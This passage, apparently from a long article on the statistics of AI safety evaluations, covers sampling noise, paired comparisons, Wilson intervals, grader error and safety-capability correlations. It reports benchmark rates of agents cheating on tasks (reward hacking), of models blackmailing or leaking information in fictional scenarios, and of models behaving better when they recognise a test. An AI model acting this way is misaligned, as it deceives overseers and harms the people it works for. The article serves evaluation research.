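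Some evaluators instead set the sampling temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's answers, to zero. Miller advises against doing this just to reduce noise, because it can change what the test measures. For example, a model might choose between a safe and an unsafe answer and pick the unsafe one 10 percent of the time on every prompt. At temperature zero it always gives the more likely answer, so its measured failure rate is zero.

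Errors of this kind seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing (2026) that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60 percent too small. A nominal 95 percent interval would then contain the true value only about 57 to 76 percent of the time.

### Two models on the same prompts

Using the same prompts for every model helps when comparing them, because the effect of an unusually hard batch mostly cancels out of the difference between their scores. Miller therefore recommends subtracting one model's score from the other's on each prompt and computing the standard error from those differences.

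Suppose models A and B answer the same 400 prompts. A fails on 40, or 10 percent, and B fails on 28, or 7 percent. Their results overlap as follows:

| | B fails | B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fails | 22 | 18 | 40 |
| A passes | 6 | 354 | 360 |
| Total | 28 | 372 | 400 |

An analyst who sees only the two totals has to treat them as independent. The standard error of the difference is then √(0.10 × 0.90/400 + 0.07 × 0.93/400), or 1.97 points. The 95% interval for the 3-point difference is −0.9 to 6.9 points, which includes zero, so the difference isn't significant.

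With the full table, the analyst can ignore the 376 prompts on which the models did equally well. Only 24 prompts separate them, 18 in favour of B and 6 in favour of A. The paired standard error is

√((24/400 − 0.03²)/400)

or 1.22 points, and the interval runs from 0.6 to 5.4. McNemar's test, which asks how often 24 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 18 to 6, gives a p-value of 0.023. Without pairing, the analyst would need about 1,050 prompts per model to get the same precision.

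The benefit depends on how much the failures overlap. If the totals had still been 40 and 28 but the models had failed together on only 10 prompts, the split would have been 30 to 18, and the interval would have run from −0.4 to 6.4.

Pairing reduces the number of prompts needed to compare rare failures, but the number is still large. Detecting the fall from 1 percent to 0.5 percent with 80 percent power would take about 1,600 prompts even in the most favourable case, where the safer model fails only on prompts that the other model also fails.

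A trend can also benefit when every model answers the same prompts. An analyst can then fit a separate slope to each prompt's results across the models. The average of these slopes is the slope of the overall trend. The spread of the slopes gives the sampling error of that average, which already accounts for some prompts being harder for every model but does not include variation between models.

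All of this requires results for individual prompts, but companies often publish only totals. In *evalci*, a software library for these tests, Chandrahas (2026) compared nine models using only their published MMLU scores. Although MMLU has 14,042 questions, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking, each between 0.8 and 1.3 points, weren't significant after a correction for all 36 possible comparisons. A paired test might have separated some of these models, but it would have required their individual answers.

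### Intervals for small tests

The familiar interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of an estimate relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which averages of many independent results follow an approximate bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows how this interval fails when there are too few results. If a model fails on none of the prompts, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval has no width, as if the test had proved that the model never fails. With one failure in 125 prompts, the interval for the failure rate runs from an impossible −0.8 percent to 2.4 percent.

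Bowyer and colleagues simulated tens of thousands of small tests in which they knew the true rate. With 100 questions, 95 percent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time. That figure is an average over true rates spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, and coverage is worse near the ends, where the approximation behind the intervals is least accurate. For a model with a 1 percent failure rate, 37 percent of tests with 100 prompts would show no failures and produce an interval of zero width. The 95 percent interval would therefore contain the true rate only about 63 percent of the time.

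More prompts don't necessarily solve the problem. If the true rate is 0.1 percent, a test with 1,000 prompts also has a 37 percent chance of showing no failures. Miller recommends the CLT and suggests that new tests have at least 1,000 questions. This is good advice for measuring ability, where scores are seldom close to 0 or 100 percent, but for rare safety failures the normal approximation can be inaccurate even with 1,000 questions.

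Better intervals are easy to compute. For a single failure rate, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, whose ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the measured rate and z is 1.96. For no failures in 100 prompts it runs from 0 to 3.7 percent. The Clopper-Pearson interval comes from exact binomial probabilities and guarantees at least 95 percent coverage, but it is usually wider than it needs to be. Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian interval, which starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely and updates on the results.

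The Bayesian interval did very well in the paper's simulations, partly because the true rates were drawn from the same uniform distribution that the interval assumes, which makes correct average coverage almost automatic. In simulations with other distributions, the Bayesian interval generally did no worse than the CLT interval and often did better.

Fisher's exact test avoids the approximation when comparing two small samples, but it tends to miss real differences. For clustered data, Miller's clustered standard errors also gave intervals that were too narrow in the small simulated tests, and only a Bayesian model of the clusters worked at every sample size. Bootstrapping, which resamples the data, didn't fix the problem either, because if every result in a test is a pass, every resample contains only passes too.

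### Gray Swan's reward-hacking test

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest score of 20 models, at 0.8 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 4.1 percent for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

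Astra's score of 0.8 percent may come from more than one case of cheating. If each scenario had a single variant, there would be 125 runs, and each case of cheating would add 0.8 percent to a model's score. Every score would then be a multiple of 0.8 percent, but GPT-6.2 Sol's 1.1 percent is not, and neither are the scores of 4.1 and 62.8 percent. Gray Swan defines the score as the average of the 25 scenarios' cheating rates, so some scenarios probably have several variants, or some runs dropped out.

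Even so, treating the test as 125 independent runs gives a reasonable estimate of its precision. According to Faisal, the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 percent, about as wide as 140 independent runs would give. The table shows approximate Wilson intervals for 125 independent runs and for only 25, which would be the right number if a model either always or never cheated in a given scenario.

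| Model | Score | 125 independent runs | 25 independent scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 0.1–4.4% | 0.0–14.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 1.8–9.2% | 0.7–19.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 4.4–14.1% | 2.2–25.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% | 9.1–21.3% | 5.3–32.5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 42.2–59.5% | 32.5–69.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 54.1–70.8% | 43.4–78.8% |

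Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash clearly cheat more than Astra and the two Claude models at 4.1 percent. The difference is significant even with only 25 independent results per model and a correction for all 190 pairs among the 20 models. The test can't show whether Grok or Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats more, because their 12-point gap narrowly misses significance even with 125 independent runs.

Astra's lead over the two Claude models isn't established either. If we treat the scores as one and five failures in 125 runs each, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.21. All the models took the same scenarios, so a paired comparison might detect a difference that this test misses. Suppose Opus 5.5 cheated more often than Astra in five scenarios and less often in none. Five differences would all go the same way by chance 2 times in 32, for a p-value of 0.06. Six would give a p-value of 0.03, which is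 below the usual 0.05 threshold.

The 10-point gap between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 is significant if the 125 runs are independent, but not if clustering by scenario leaves effectively only 25. With five runs per scenario, the gap stays significant as long as the correlation between runs of the same scenario is below about 0.26. Gray Swan's interval for Opus 5.5 is close to the one for independent runs, which suggests that the model's cheating was spread over several scenarios, so the improvement is probably real. Astra's lead over Gemini 4 Neon is also significant for 125 independent runs but not for 25.

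A trend fitted to the six lowest-scoring models would be based on scores spanning 3.3 points, while the standard error for Opus 5.5 alone is about 1.7 points. Without pairing, confirming a difference as large as the one between Astra and the two Claude models would take about 340 independent runs per model.

Adding scenarios is more efficient than repeating the same ones more often. If runs of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.3, 25 scenarios run five times each are equivalent to about 57 independent runs. Running each scenario 20 times would raise that to 75, and no number of repeats could raise it above 83. Running 50 scenarios five times each would be equivalent to 114 independent runs, with half as many actual runs as 25 scenarios repeated 20 times.

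## Experiments that repeat the test on the same model

An evaluator can measure within-model noise directly by testing one model several times and changing only one thing between tests, such as the random sampling, the wording of the prompts or the grader. Since the model stays the same, any change in its score is noise.

### Running the same prompts again

A language model chooses each word partly at random, so it can refuse a request once and comply the next time. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how often this happens in four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model answered 876 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench at four temperatures between 0 and 1.0, with five random seeds (numbers that start the random choices) at each temperature. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each of the 70,080 responses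 as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

A prompt flips if its responses don't all get the same label. On average across the four models, 7.8 percent of prompts flipped between seeds at temperature 0, and 19.4 percent did at temperature 1.0. A model at temperature 0 should always pick the most likely word, but small rounding differences in the hardware can change its answer. Llama gave word-for-word identical answers across all five seeds on 73 percent of prompts, while Qwen 2.5 did so on 18 percent.

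The share of prompts whose label flips between runs depends heavily on the topic. Of the 112 copyright requests, 89 percent got their most common label in fewer than 16 of 20 runs, while none of the 15 self-harm requests did. The share also depends on which labels are used. Across all 20 combinations of temperature and seed, 24.9 percent of prompts flipped with three labels. With two labels, 17.8 percent flipped if partial compliance counted as unsafe and 11.4 percent if it counted as safe.

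Larsen also measured how well one or more runs predict the majority label of all 20. For Llama 3.1 8B, one response matched the majority 92.5 percent of the time, three responses 95.1 percent and ten responses 97.8 percent. These figures are slightly too high because the responses being compared also count toward the majority. At a fixed temperature of 1.0, one response matched the majority of five 90.3 percent of the time.

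Larsen concludes that single-run safety tests are unreliable, which is right for the verdict on any one prompt. A failure rate is more reliable because it averages hundreds of verdicts, and most of the changes between runs cancel. Suppose a model never fails on 800 of 1,000 prompts and fails 30 percent of the time on each of the other 200, so its true failure rate is 6 percent. If an evaluator runs the test twice, about 84 prompts will get different verdicts. Roughly half will change from safe to unsafe and half the reverse, so the two measured failure rates will typically differ by only 0.9 percentage points.

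The same example shows why flip rates aren't comparable between studies that use different numbers of runs. Five runs per prompt would reveal flips on about 166 of the 1,000 prompts, and 20 runs would reveal flips on nearly all of the 200 unstable prompts, though the model is equally unstable in both cases.

Sampling noise still matters for a trend. In this example, it accounts for about three quarters of the variance of a single-run failure rate. Running each prompt five times would reduce the standard error from 0.75 to 0.48 points. Giving every model the same prompts doesn't remove this noise, because each model samples its own answers.

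Changing the temperature can also change the failure rate itself. In Larsen's tests, full compliance was lowest, at 3.0 percent, when the temperature was 1.0, possibly because the answers became less coherent. If an analyst tests some models at one temperature and others at another, part of the difference in their failure rates may come from the temperature.

If a score counts a prompt as failed whenever any run fails, it rises with the number of runs, so every model in the panel needs the same number. Such a score is useful for judging the risk from persistent attackers. For the 454 combinations of model and prompt that produced at least one fully compliant answer, Larsen estimated that an attacker would typically need two tries to get one.

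### Rewording the prompts

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, took 370 harmful requests and put each into five forms: the original English, a paraphrase made by translating it into another language and back, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question. Five models answered all 1,850 prompts at temperature 0, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers. The failure rates, in percent, were as follows:

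| Model | Original | Paraphrase | Chinese | Mixed | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6 | 7.3 | 13.5 | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9 | 14.3 | 7.8 | 6.5 | 7.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 | 13.2 | 15.1 | 15.1 | 10.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9 | 13.8 | 20.0 | 19.2 | 6.8 |

GPT-4o had the lowest failure rate in every form of the test, but the order of the other models changed. DeepSeek-V3 was the least safe of the five models on the original requests and the second safest on the indirect ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash failed at almost the same rate in the original English, but Flash failed nearly twice as often as Pro in Chinese, so whether the larger model appears safer depends on the language.

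Some of these changes come from the requests rather than the models. The grader judged that 92 to 94 percent of the paraphrased, translated and mixed prompts kept their harmful intent, but only 82 percent of the indirect ones did. That probably explains part of DeepSeek's improvement. After a correction for multiple comparisons, 6 of the 20 changes from the original form were significant, and most of those were decreases.

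Zhou and colleagues conclude that testing only the original wording underestimates unsafe behaviour. Depending on the model, between 5 and 13 percent of requests got a safe response in the original wording but an unsafe one in at least one other. Their conclusion holds for the share of requests that fail in any of several wordings, which cannot fall as wordings are added. But it doesn't hold for the average failure rate, which across the five models was 12.4 percent on the original requests and about 10.5 percent on the reworded ones.

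Repeating the original prompts would not have revealed any of this. Zhou and colleagues ran them five times on GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 at temperature 0, and no verdict changed from safe to unsafe, although 98 percent of DeepSeek's repeated answers differed in their text. Larsen measured a flip rate of 7.8 percent at the same temperature, but on smaller models, with three labels instead of two and a grader that sampled its outputs at random.

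Rewording has a similar effect on harmless requests. In the same study, models refused at least one reworded version of 6 to 18 percent of the harmless prompts they had answered in their original form. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) describes a larger test of rewording, with 2,000 requests and five paraphrases of each. The test keeps only paraphrases that received middling scores from automatic safety filters, so a model will probably switch between answering and refusing more often here than in ordinary use.

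A model's results on five wordings of the same request are correlated, so the analyst has to treat each request, with all its versions, as one cluster. If the results were independent, GPT-4o's failure rates imply that it would fail on at least one version of 26 percent of the requests, but it did so on only 12 percent. For DeepSeek-V3, the figures are 58 and 25 percent.

The 1,850 prompts use only five styles of wording, three of which came from the same translation software. Sending 10,000 requests in those five styles would measure each style's failure rate very precisely but would add no information about a sixth. Most safety tests have the same problem to a greater degree because they use only one style.

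### Grading the same responses again

Graders also make errors. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) asked four small models to mark recorded agent episodes as safe or unsafe under a written safety policy. GPT-5.4-mini graded 500 episodes, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 graded 200 each, and Gemini 3 Flash returned usable results for 245. When the graders received exactly the same input again at temperature 0, 0.7 to 6.8 percent of verdict pairs disagreed.

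Weng and colleagues then rewrote the policy, and three human annotators confirmed that its meaning had not changed. Compared with a simple rerun, restructuring the policy's sentences flipped an extra 10.4 percent of Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts, and moving the exceptions to the front flipped an extra 9.1 percent of DeepSeek's. A larger grader, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no extra flips from the rewrites, but its verdicts still disagreed in 6.3 percent of simple reruns.

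Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 32 to 71 percent of verdicts, nearly always from unsafe to safe. A grader should respond this way, but failure rates from evaluators with different policies therefore aren't comparable, even if they used the same grader and responses.

The wording of the grader's instructions can change the failure rate much more than these flips suggest. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded six models' responses to 400 HarmBench requests under 12 sets of instructions that all defined harm the same way. DeepSeek V3's failure rate ranged from 13.3 to 37.5 percent depending on the instructions, while GPT-4.1's ranged from 3.2 to 5.2 percent.

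The order of the models was fairly stable, since switching from one set of instructions to another changed the order of roughly one pair of models in 15 on average. But the gap between DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4.1 was 10 points under one set and 32 under another, so a trend line through these models would keep its direction, but its slope would triple. Most of the difference between sets came from copyright requests, where the failure rate changed by up to 39.6 points, compared with at most 5.4 in any other category. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment can't show which instructions gave the most accurate results.

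### Random and systematic grader error

Some grader errors are random, so the grader may judge the same response differently on another try. Their effect on a failure rate shrinks as the number of responses grows. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, the grader gave 98.5 percent of 600 responses the same label twice, and it accounted for only 2 to 16 percent of the variability in comparisons. Most of the rest came from the randomness of the tested models.

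With enough responses, the measured failure rate settles on the share of responses that the grader flags on average, which can still be far from the true failure rate. For example, a grader that always flags safe answers about explosives makes a systematic error that more prompts or reruns will not reduce.

Two numbers describe systematic error when a grader gives yes-or-no verdicts. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and specificity is the share of safe responses that it passes. If the true failure rate is θ, the measured rate is

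measured rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

The first term is the failures that the grader catches, and the second is its false alarms. Solving for θ gives a correction:

θ = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language-model graders.

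Suppose a grader has 90 percent sensitivity and 97 percent specificity, so it catches 90 percent of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 3 percent of safe ones. If the true failure rate halves from 2 percent to 1 percent, the measured rate falls by less than a fifth, from 4.7 to 3.9 percent. Most of the flagged responses are false alarms because safe responses far outnumber unsafe ones.

The grader's errors also make the improvement harder to detect. An evaluator would need about 8,500 prompts per model for 80 percent power with this grader, compared with about 2,300 with a perfect one.

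Real graders can be worse. *SARSteer* (2025), which proposes a safety method for models that take audio input, compared its grader with human labels on 500 responses. The grader flagged 183 of the 186 responses that people called unsafe and 43 of the 314 that they called safe, giving it a sensitivity of 98 percent and a specificity of 86 percent. If those figures held for a model whose true failure rate fell from 2 to 1 percent, the measured rate would fall from 15.4 to 14.5 percent.

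Corrected failure rates are only as accurate as the estimates of sensitivity and specificity used to calculate them. If people had labelled 500 safe responses to estimate the 97 percent specificity, its standard error would be about 0.8 points. That alone would give the corrected rate of 2 percent a standard error of about 0.9 points, nearly as large as the improvement.

The difference between two models is much easier to correct if the grader is equally accurate on both. The false alarms then cancel, and the true difference is the measured difference divided by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). In the example, that is 0.87 / 0.87, or 1 point, and a small error in the specificity barely changes it.

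### How a grader can create a trend

A grader whose accuracy changes with the model it grades can create a false safety trend. Suppose that five models all have a true failure rate of 5 percent, and that the grader wrongly flags 1 percent of safe responses. More capable models fail in subtler ways, for example by hiding a security flaw in a long piece of working code, so the grader catches 95 percent of the weakest model's failures but only 85, 75, 65 and 55 percent of the failures of the successively more capable models. The measured failure rates are then 5.7, 5.2, 4.7, 4.2 and 3.7 percent. They fall in a straight line by about a third, although all five models are equally unsafe. Testing each model on more prompts would only make the false trend more convincing.

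False alarms could produce a trend in the opposite direction. The SARSteer grader wrongly flagged safe responses because of their topic. A careful, safe answer on a sensitive subject gives such a grader more to flag than a flat refusal does. Suppose newer models give more such answers and the false-alarm rate rises from 1 to 5 percent. If sensitivity stays at 90 percent and the true failure rate stays at 2 percent, the measured rate would rise from 2.8 to 6.7 percent.

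These trends are invented, but there is good evidence that graders are more accurate on some models than on others. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared safety graders with human labels on responses to adversarial attacks and found that accuracy depended strongly on which model wrote the responses. Many graders performed close to random guessing. Random grader error also varies by model. Larsen's grader gave different labels to 0.4 percent of pairs of identical responses from Llama and 3.6 percent of those from Qwen 2.5.

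Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, reports a case where grading by language models reversed a comparison. Two language models graded answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with known correct answers. Measured against those answers, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. One grader rated it 12.7 points less accurate and the other 11.5 points less accurate, and both confidence intervals excluded zero. The graders were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when Gemma 3 had written them.

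Correcting both models with one shared sensitivity and specificity made the result worse, at −33 and −22 points. Separate corrections for each model gave intervals too wide to be useful. Fiedler got the best results from PPI++, in which people label a sample of each model's responses and the grader's verdicts on the rest only refine the estimate. Its estimate had the right direction but put Gemma 3's lead at about 14 points.

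Biology was an extreme case, since one grader was barely better than chance on Gemma 3's answers. But Fiedler also found a false gap in mathematics, where the graders were moderately accurate on both models. Gemma 3 was actually 0.3 points ahead, but the graders' scores put Qwen ahead by 4 or 5 points. A grader can therefore produce a false gap as large as many of the differences on a safety chart. These experiments tested accuracy on fairly small models, though, so they don't show how large the problem is in safety tests of frontier models.

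One remedy is for people to check a sample of every model's responses, but this takes a lot of labelling. When failures are rare, each percentage point of specificity the grader loses adds about a point to the measured failure rate. To detect a drop in specificity from 97 to 95 percent with 80 percent power, people would have to label about 1,500 safe responses from each model. Sensitivity is even harder to measure when failures are rare. A random sample of 500 responses from a model that fails 1 percent of the time contains about five failures. If the grader catches four of them, the 95 percent interval for its sensitivity runs from 38 to 96 percent.

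### What the usual standard error leaves out

The usual standard error of a failure rate covers the choice of prompts and the randomness of individual responses. It does not account for the choice of grader or the wording of the instructions, which another evaluator might have chosen differently. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) estimated how much this matters by varying all of these choices together.

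In the safety experiment, three graders assessed 141 responses from four models. Each grader used five versions of the instructions at three temperatures and repeated every combination eight times, producing 50,760 verdicts at a cost of about $12. In the April 2026 version of the paper, the usual standard error was 43 percent too small for this experiment and 57 percent too small for MMLU. Nominal 95 percent intervals for the safety experiment contained the true value only 80 percent of the time. A later version reports that the usual standard error was 53 to 70 percent too small in tests of safety and of political ideology, so a realistic one would be roughly two to three times as large.

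The graders mostly agreed about the overall failure rate but disagreed about which responses were unsafe, and this disagreement made up 44 percent of the variance. The wording of their instructions contributed only 4 percent, which Messing calls a lower bound. Zhang's swings of up to 24 points came mainly from copyright requests, so the two results may be compatible. How much wording matters probably depends on how many borderline responses a test contains.

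Using three graders and three sets of instructions, instead of one of each, reduced the standard error by 49 percent. This cost nine times as much, which is still very little money for a test of this size. Running every combination cost 120 times as much as the simplest design and reduced the standard error by only another 3 percent.

Adding prompts while keeping one grader can make the reported interval less likely to contain the true failure rate. Suppose the true rate is 10 percent and the choice of grader typically shifts the measured rate by 2 points. With 400 prompts, the usual 95 percent interval would contain the true rate about 76 percent of the time. With 10,000 prompts, it would do so only 23 percent of the time, because the interval narrows around the rate that one grader measures. Messing found the same pattern with votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between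 two models' answers. When a single grader with one set of instructions replaced the voters, the intervals had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons but only 78 percent coverage with 2,000.

Some developers report intervals that are narrower still, because they reflect only the variation across repeated attempts at the same tasks. Messing cites OpenAI's 2025 GPT-5 system card, which uses this method and warns that the intervals may be too narrow.

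An analyst shouldn't simply double every standard error in a safety trend, though. A grader that is equally harsh on all the models shifts the whole line without changing its slope. Only errors that differ between models affect the slope, and Messing's framework doesn't estimate how the grader and the tested model interact. The right adjustment for a trend could therefore be smaller or larger than one based on Messing's figures.

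Messing's reanalysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of how well agents complete tasks on the command line, estimates one error of this kind. It covers 17 models and six harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. Changing the harness helped some models more than others, typically by about 3.5 points. The leaderboard's published intervals separated 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models, but all 16 pairs overlapped once Messing added the harness effect. Safety tests of agents also need a harness, so they may well have a similar problem.

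### Testing a model against itself

A null test checks the whole measurement procedure. The evaluator takes two independent samples from the same model and compares them as if they came from different models. The true difference is zero, so a sound procedure should find a significant difference only about 5 percent of the time.

*A Calibrated Instrument* ran this test on 40 model configurations, such as fine-tuned versions of one model with its reasoning switched on or off. Each configuration answered 30 questions about self-interest twice, in six wordings per question. The study treated each question and its six wordings as one unit. The two samples typically differed by about 3 points, and the difference was significant in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected. This result is reassuring but imprecise, because a procedure with a true false-alarm rate of almost 15 percent would produce two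 or fewer significant differences about one time in 20.

Because the typical gap is 3 points, a 3-point difference between two successive models on a test of this size may not mean that the newer one is safer. The same study found that the score of one unmodified model also varied by up to about 3 points between servers, which two samples from a single server would not reveal.

To study trends, an analyst could also sample one model five times, label the samples as models 1 to 5 and fit a line. If two samples typically differ by 3 points, the fitted line would typically rise or fall by about 2.7 points from the first sample to the fifth, and by more than 5 points about one time in 20. A trend across five different models needs to be clearly steeper than that to be worth explaining.

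A null test can't detect systematic grader error, because the grader makes the same mistakes on both samples. It also can't detect evaluation awareness, because a model that behaves better when it recognises a test would do so both times. *A Calibrated Instrument* argues that a constant grader bias also cancels when an evaluator compares one model before and after a change. This is plausible when the change is some extra training. It is much less safe to assume for a panel of models from several developers and generations, because the grader may be more accurate on some models than on others.

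Even a procedure that passes all these checks measures only within-model noise. Larsen's four models are similar in size, yet their refusal rates ranged from 78.5 percent for Gemma 3 to 92.5 percent for Qwen 3. With 876 prompts, the usual standard error of each rate is at most about 1.4 points, so sampling and the choice of prompts can't explain most of that 14-point spread. More repeats would make the four rates more precise, but testing whether such differences follow capability requires more models.

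## Surveys of many models

Several surveys have tested 10 to 40 models, and most measure each model fairly precisely. Their conclusions depend much less on measurement error than on which models they include, how many of those come from the same developer, and which score they use to measure safety.

### Safety tests that follow capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines whether common safety benchmarks measure anything besides general ability. If they don't, a developer can train a larger model and present its higher safety scores as progress on safety, which is the practice the title refers to. The models in the survey are now old, but later surveys still use versions of its method.

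The method starts with a table of results on 12 capability benchmarks, with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Ren and colleagues rescaled each column to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then computed the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the columns that spreads the models out most. Each model's capability score is

capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

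where z is the rescaled result on a benchmark and w is its weight. Benchmarks that separate the models well get larger weights. This single number captured 71 percent of the variation in the results of 26 chat models, and a separate analysis of 27 base models, which are models without chat training, gave 78 percent. Finally, Ren and colleagues computed the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, scored so that higher is safer.

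The table gives some of the results for the chat models. The intervals come from Fisher's formula and treat the 26 models as unrelated.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | questions about long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 0.89 | 0.76 to 0.95 |
| ETHICS | everyday moral judgements | 0.82 | 0.64 to 0.92 |
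| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.62 to 0.91 |
| MT-Bench | conversation quality | 0.79 | 0.57 to 0.90 |
| Discrim-Eval | equal treatment of social groups | 0.33 | −0.06 to 0.64 |
| BBQ Ambiguous | stereotypes in unclear situations | −0.37 | −0.66 to 0.02 |
| MACHIAVELLI | harmful choices in text games | −0.50 | −0.74 to −0.14 |
| Sycophancy | repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 | −0.84 to −0.38 |

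Pairs of capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68, so Ren and colleagues treated similar values for a safety benchmark as a sign that it mostly measured capability. They called correlations below 0.40 low. In *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a forum post about the paper, adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024) wrote that around half of the benchmarks had a high correlation.

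The high correlations are solid evidence, since even the lower end of the interval for MT-Bench is well above 0.40. The low correlations are much less certain, because a measured correlation of 0.33 among 26 models is compatible with a true correlation of 0.64. The survey therefore gives stronger support to the claim that many safety benchmarks correlate with capability than to the claim that the others don't.

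The panel also covered a very wide range of ability, from a model with half a billion parameters to models with 70 billion or more, which makes correlations stronger. Suppose a safety score correlates at 0.80 with capability in such a panel. If an analyst chose models whose capability scores varied only 30 percent as much, with the same slope and the same scatter around the line, the correlation would drop to about 0.37. Detecting a correlation of that size with 80 percent power would take about 55 models. A benchmark that clearly correlates with capability across small and large models could therefore show no detectable correlation among the frontier models of a single year.

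A reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* objected that more capable models tend to be newer, and that developers have usually put more safety work into them. Suppose every year better safety training cuts failures by a third and capability also rises. Safety and capability would then correlate strongly even if extra capability did nothing for safety. The reader added that anyone could lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing more models with special safety training.

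One of the authors, posting as adamk, agreed that the correlations are not causal and that they depend on the models and capability benchmarks in the survey. Adamk defended them as a practical starting point for guessing which safety problems will persist as models improve, and added that the method makes most sense for models trained by similar techniques, or even within one model family. This is a reasonable defence of using the correlations to choose research topics, but it concedes that they do not show that greater capability makes a model safer, which optimistic claims about future models rely on.

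According to the same paper, TruthfulQA scores had appeared to follow scale less closely among weaker models. A benchmark's correlation with scale can therefore change as models improve, even if the benchmark stays the same.

### Correlations that changed as the panel grew

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (July 2026) shows how much a correlation can change when researchers add models. The study began with four safety tests for AI agents and up to 22 models from nine developers. In R-Judge, a model judges which of 571 recorded agent episodes were unsafe. AgentHarm measures how much of each of 44 harmful tasks an agent completes. InjecAgent and AgentDojo hide malicious instructions in material the agent reads.

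The study also measured misalignment and resistance to jailbreaks. Misalignment was the share of decisions in which a model blackmailed someone or leaked information in fictional scenarios. Jailbreaks are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The study later extended these two tests to about 40 models from 12 developers. It measured capability by averaging rescaled MMLU and GPQA scores. The table shows five correlations before and after the study added models, with all safety scores oriented so that higher is safer. R-Judge specificity is the share of harmless episodes that a model correctly judges harmless.

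| Correlation between | Smaller panel | Approximate 95% interval | Larger panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety | −0.64 (7 models) | −0.94 to 0.22 | +0.02 (18 models) |
| R-Judge specificity and MMLU | +0.85 (9) | 0.43 to 0.97 | +0.16 (20) |
| R-Judge specificity and misalignment safety, adjusted for capability | +0.41 (18) | −0.09 to 0.74 | +0.23 (25) |
| Capability and misalignment safety | −0.44 (21) | −0.73 to −0.01 | −0.16 (40) |
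| Capability and jailbreak safety | +0.08 (21) | −0.36 to 0.49 | +0.34 (41) |

The intervals again come from Fisher's formula. In four of the five rows, the later correlation lies inside the interval for the earlier one, so computing that interval at the time would have shown that such a change was possible.

Across seven models, there seemed to be a trade-off between scores on AgentHarm and R-Judge. Models that refused harmful tasks also tended to condemn harmless episodes, as overcautious models would. But the correlation of −0.64 was not significant (p ≈ 0.14), and it vanished with 18 models. When the researchers drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Chance alone would produce about as many, since two unrelated scores reach that level in about 27 percent of seven-model groups.

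The fall from 0.85 to 0.16 is more surprising, because the first value was significant and its interval excludes 0.16. The first nine models may have differed systematically from later ones. Selection may also explain the fall, since the study computed many correlations and the ones that changed most are the ones worth describing. Those correlations probably exaggerate how unstable a typical one is.

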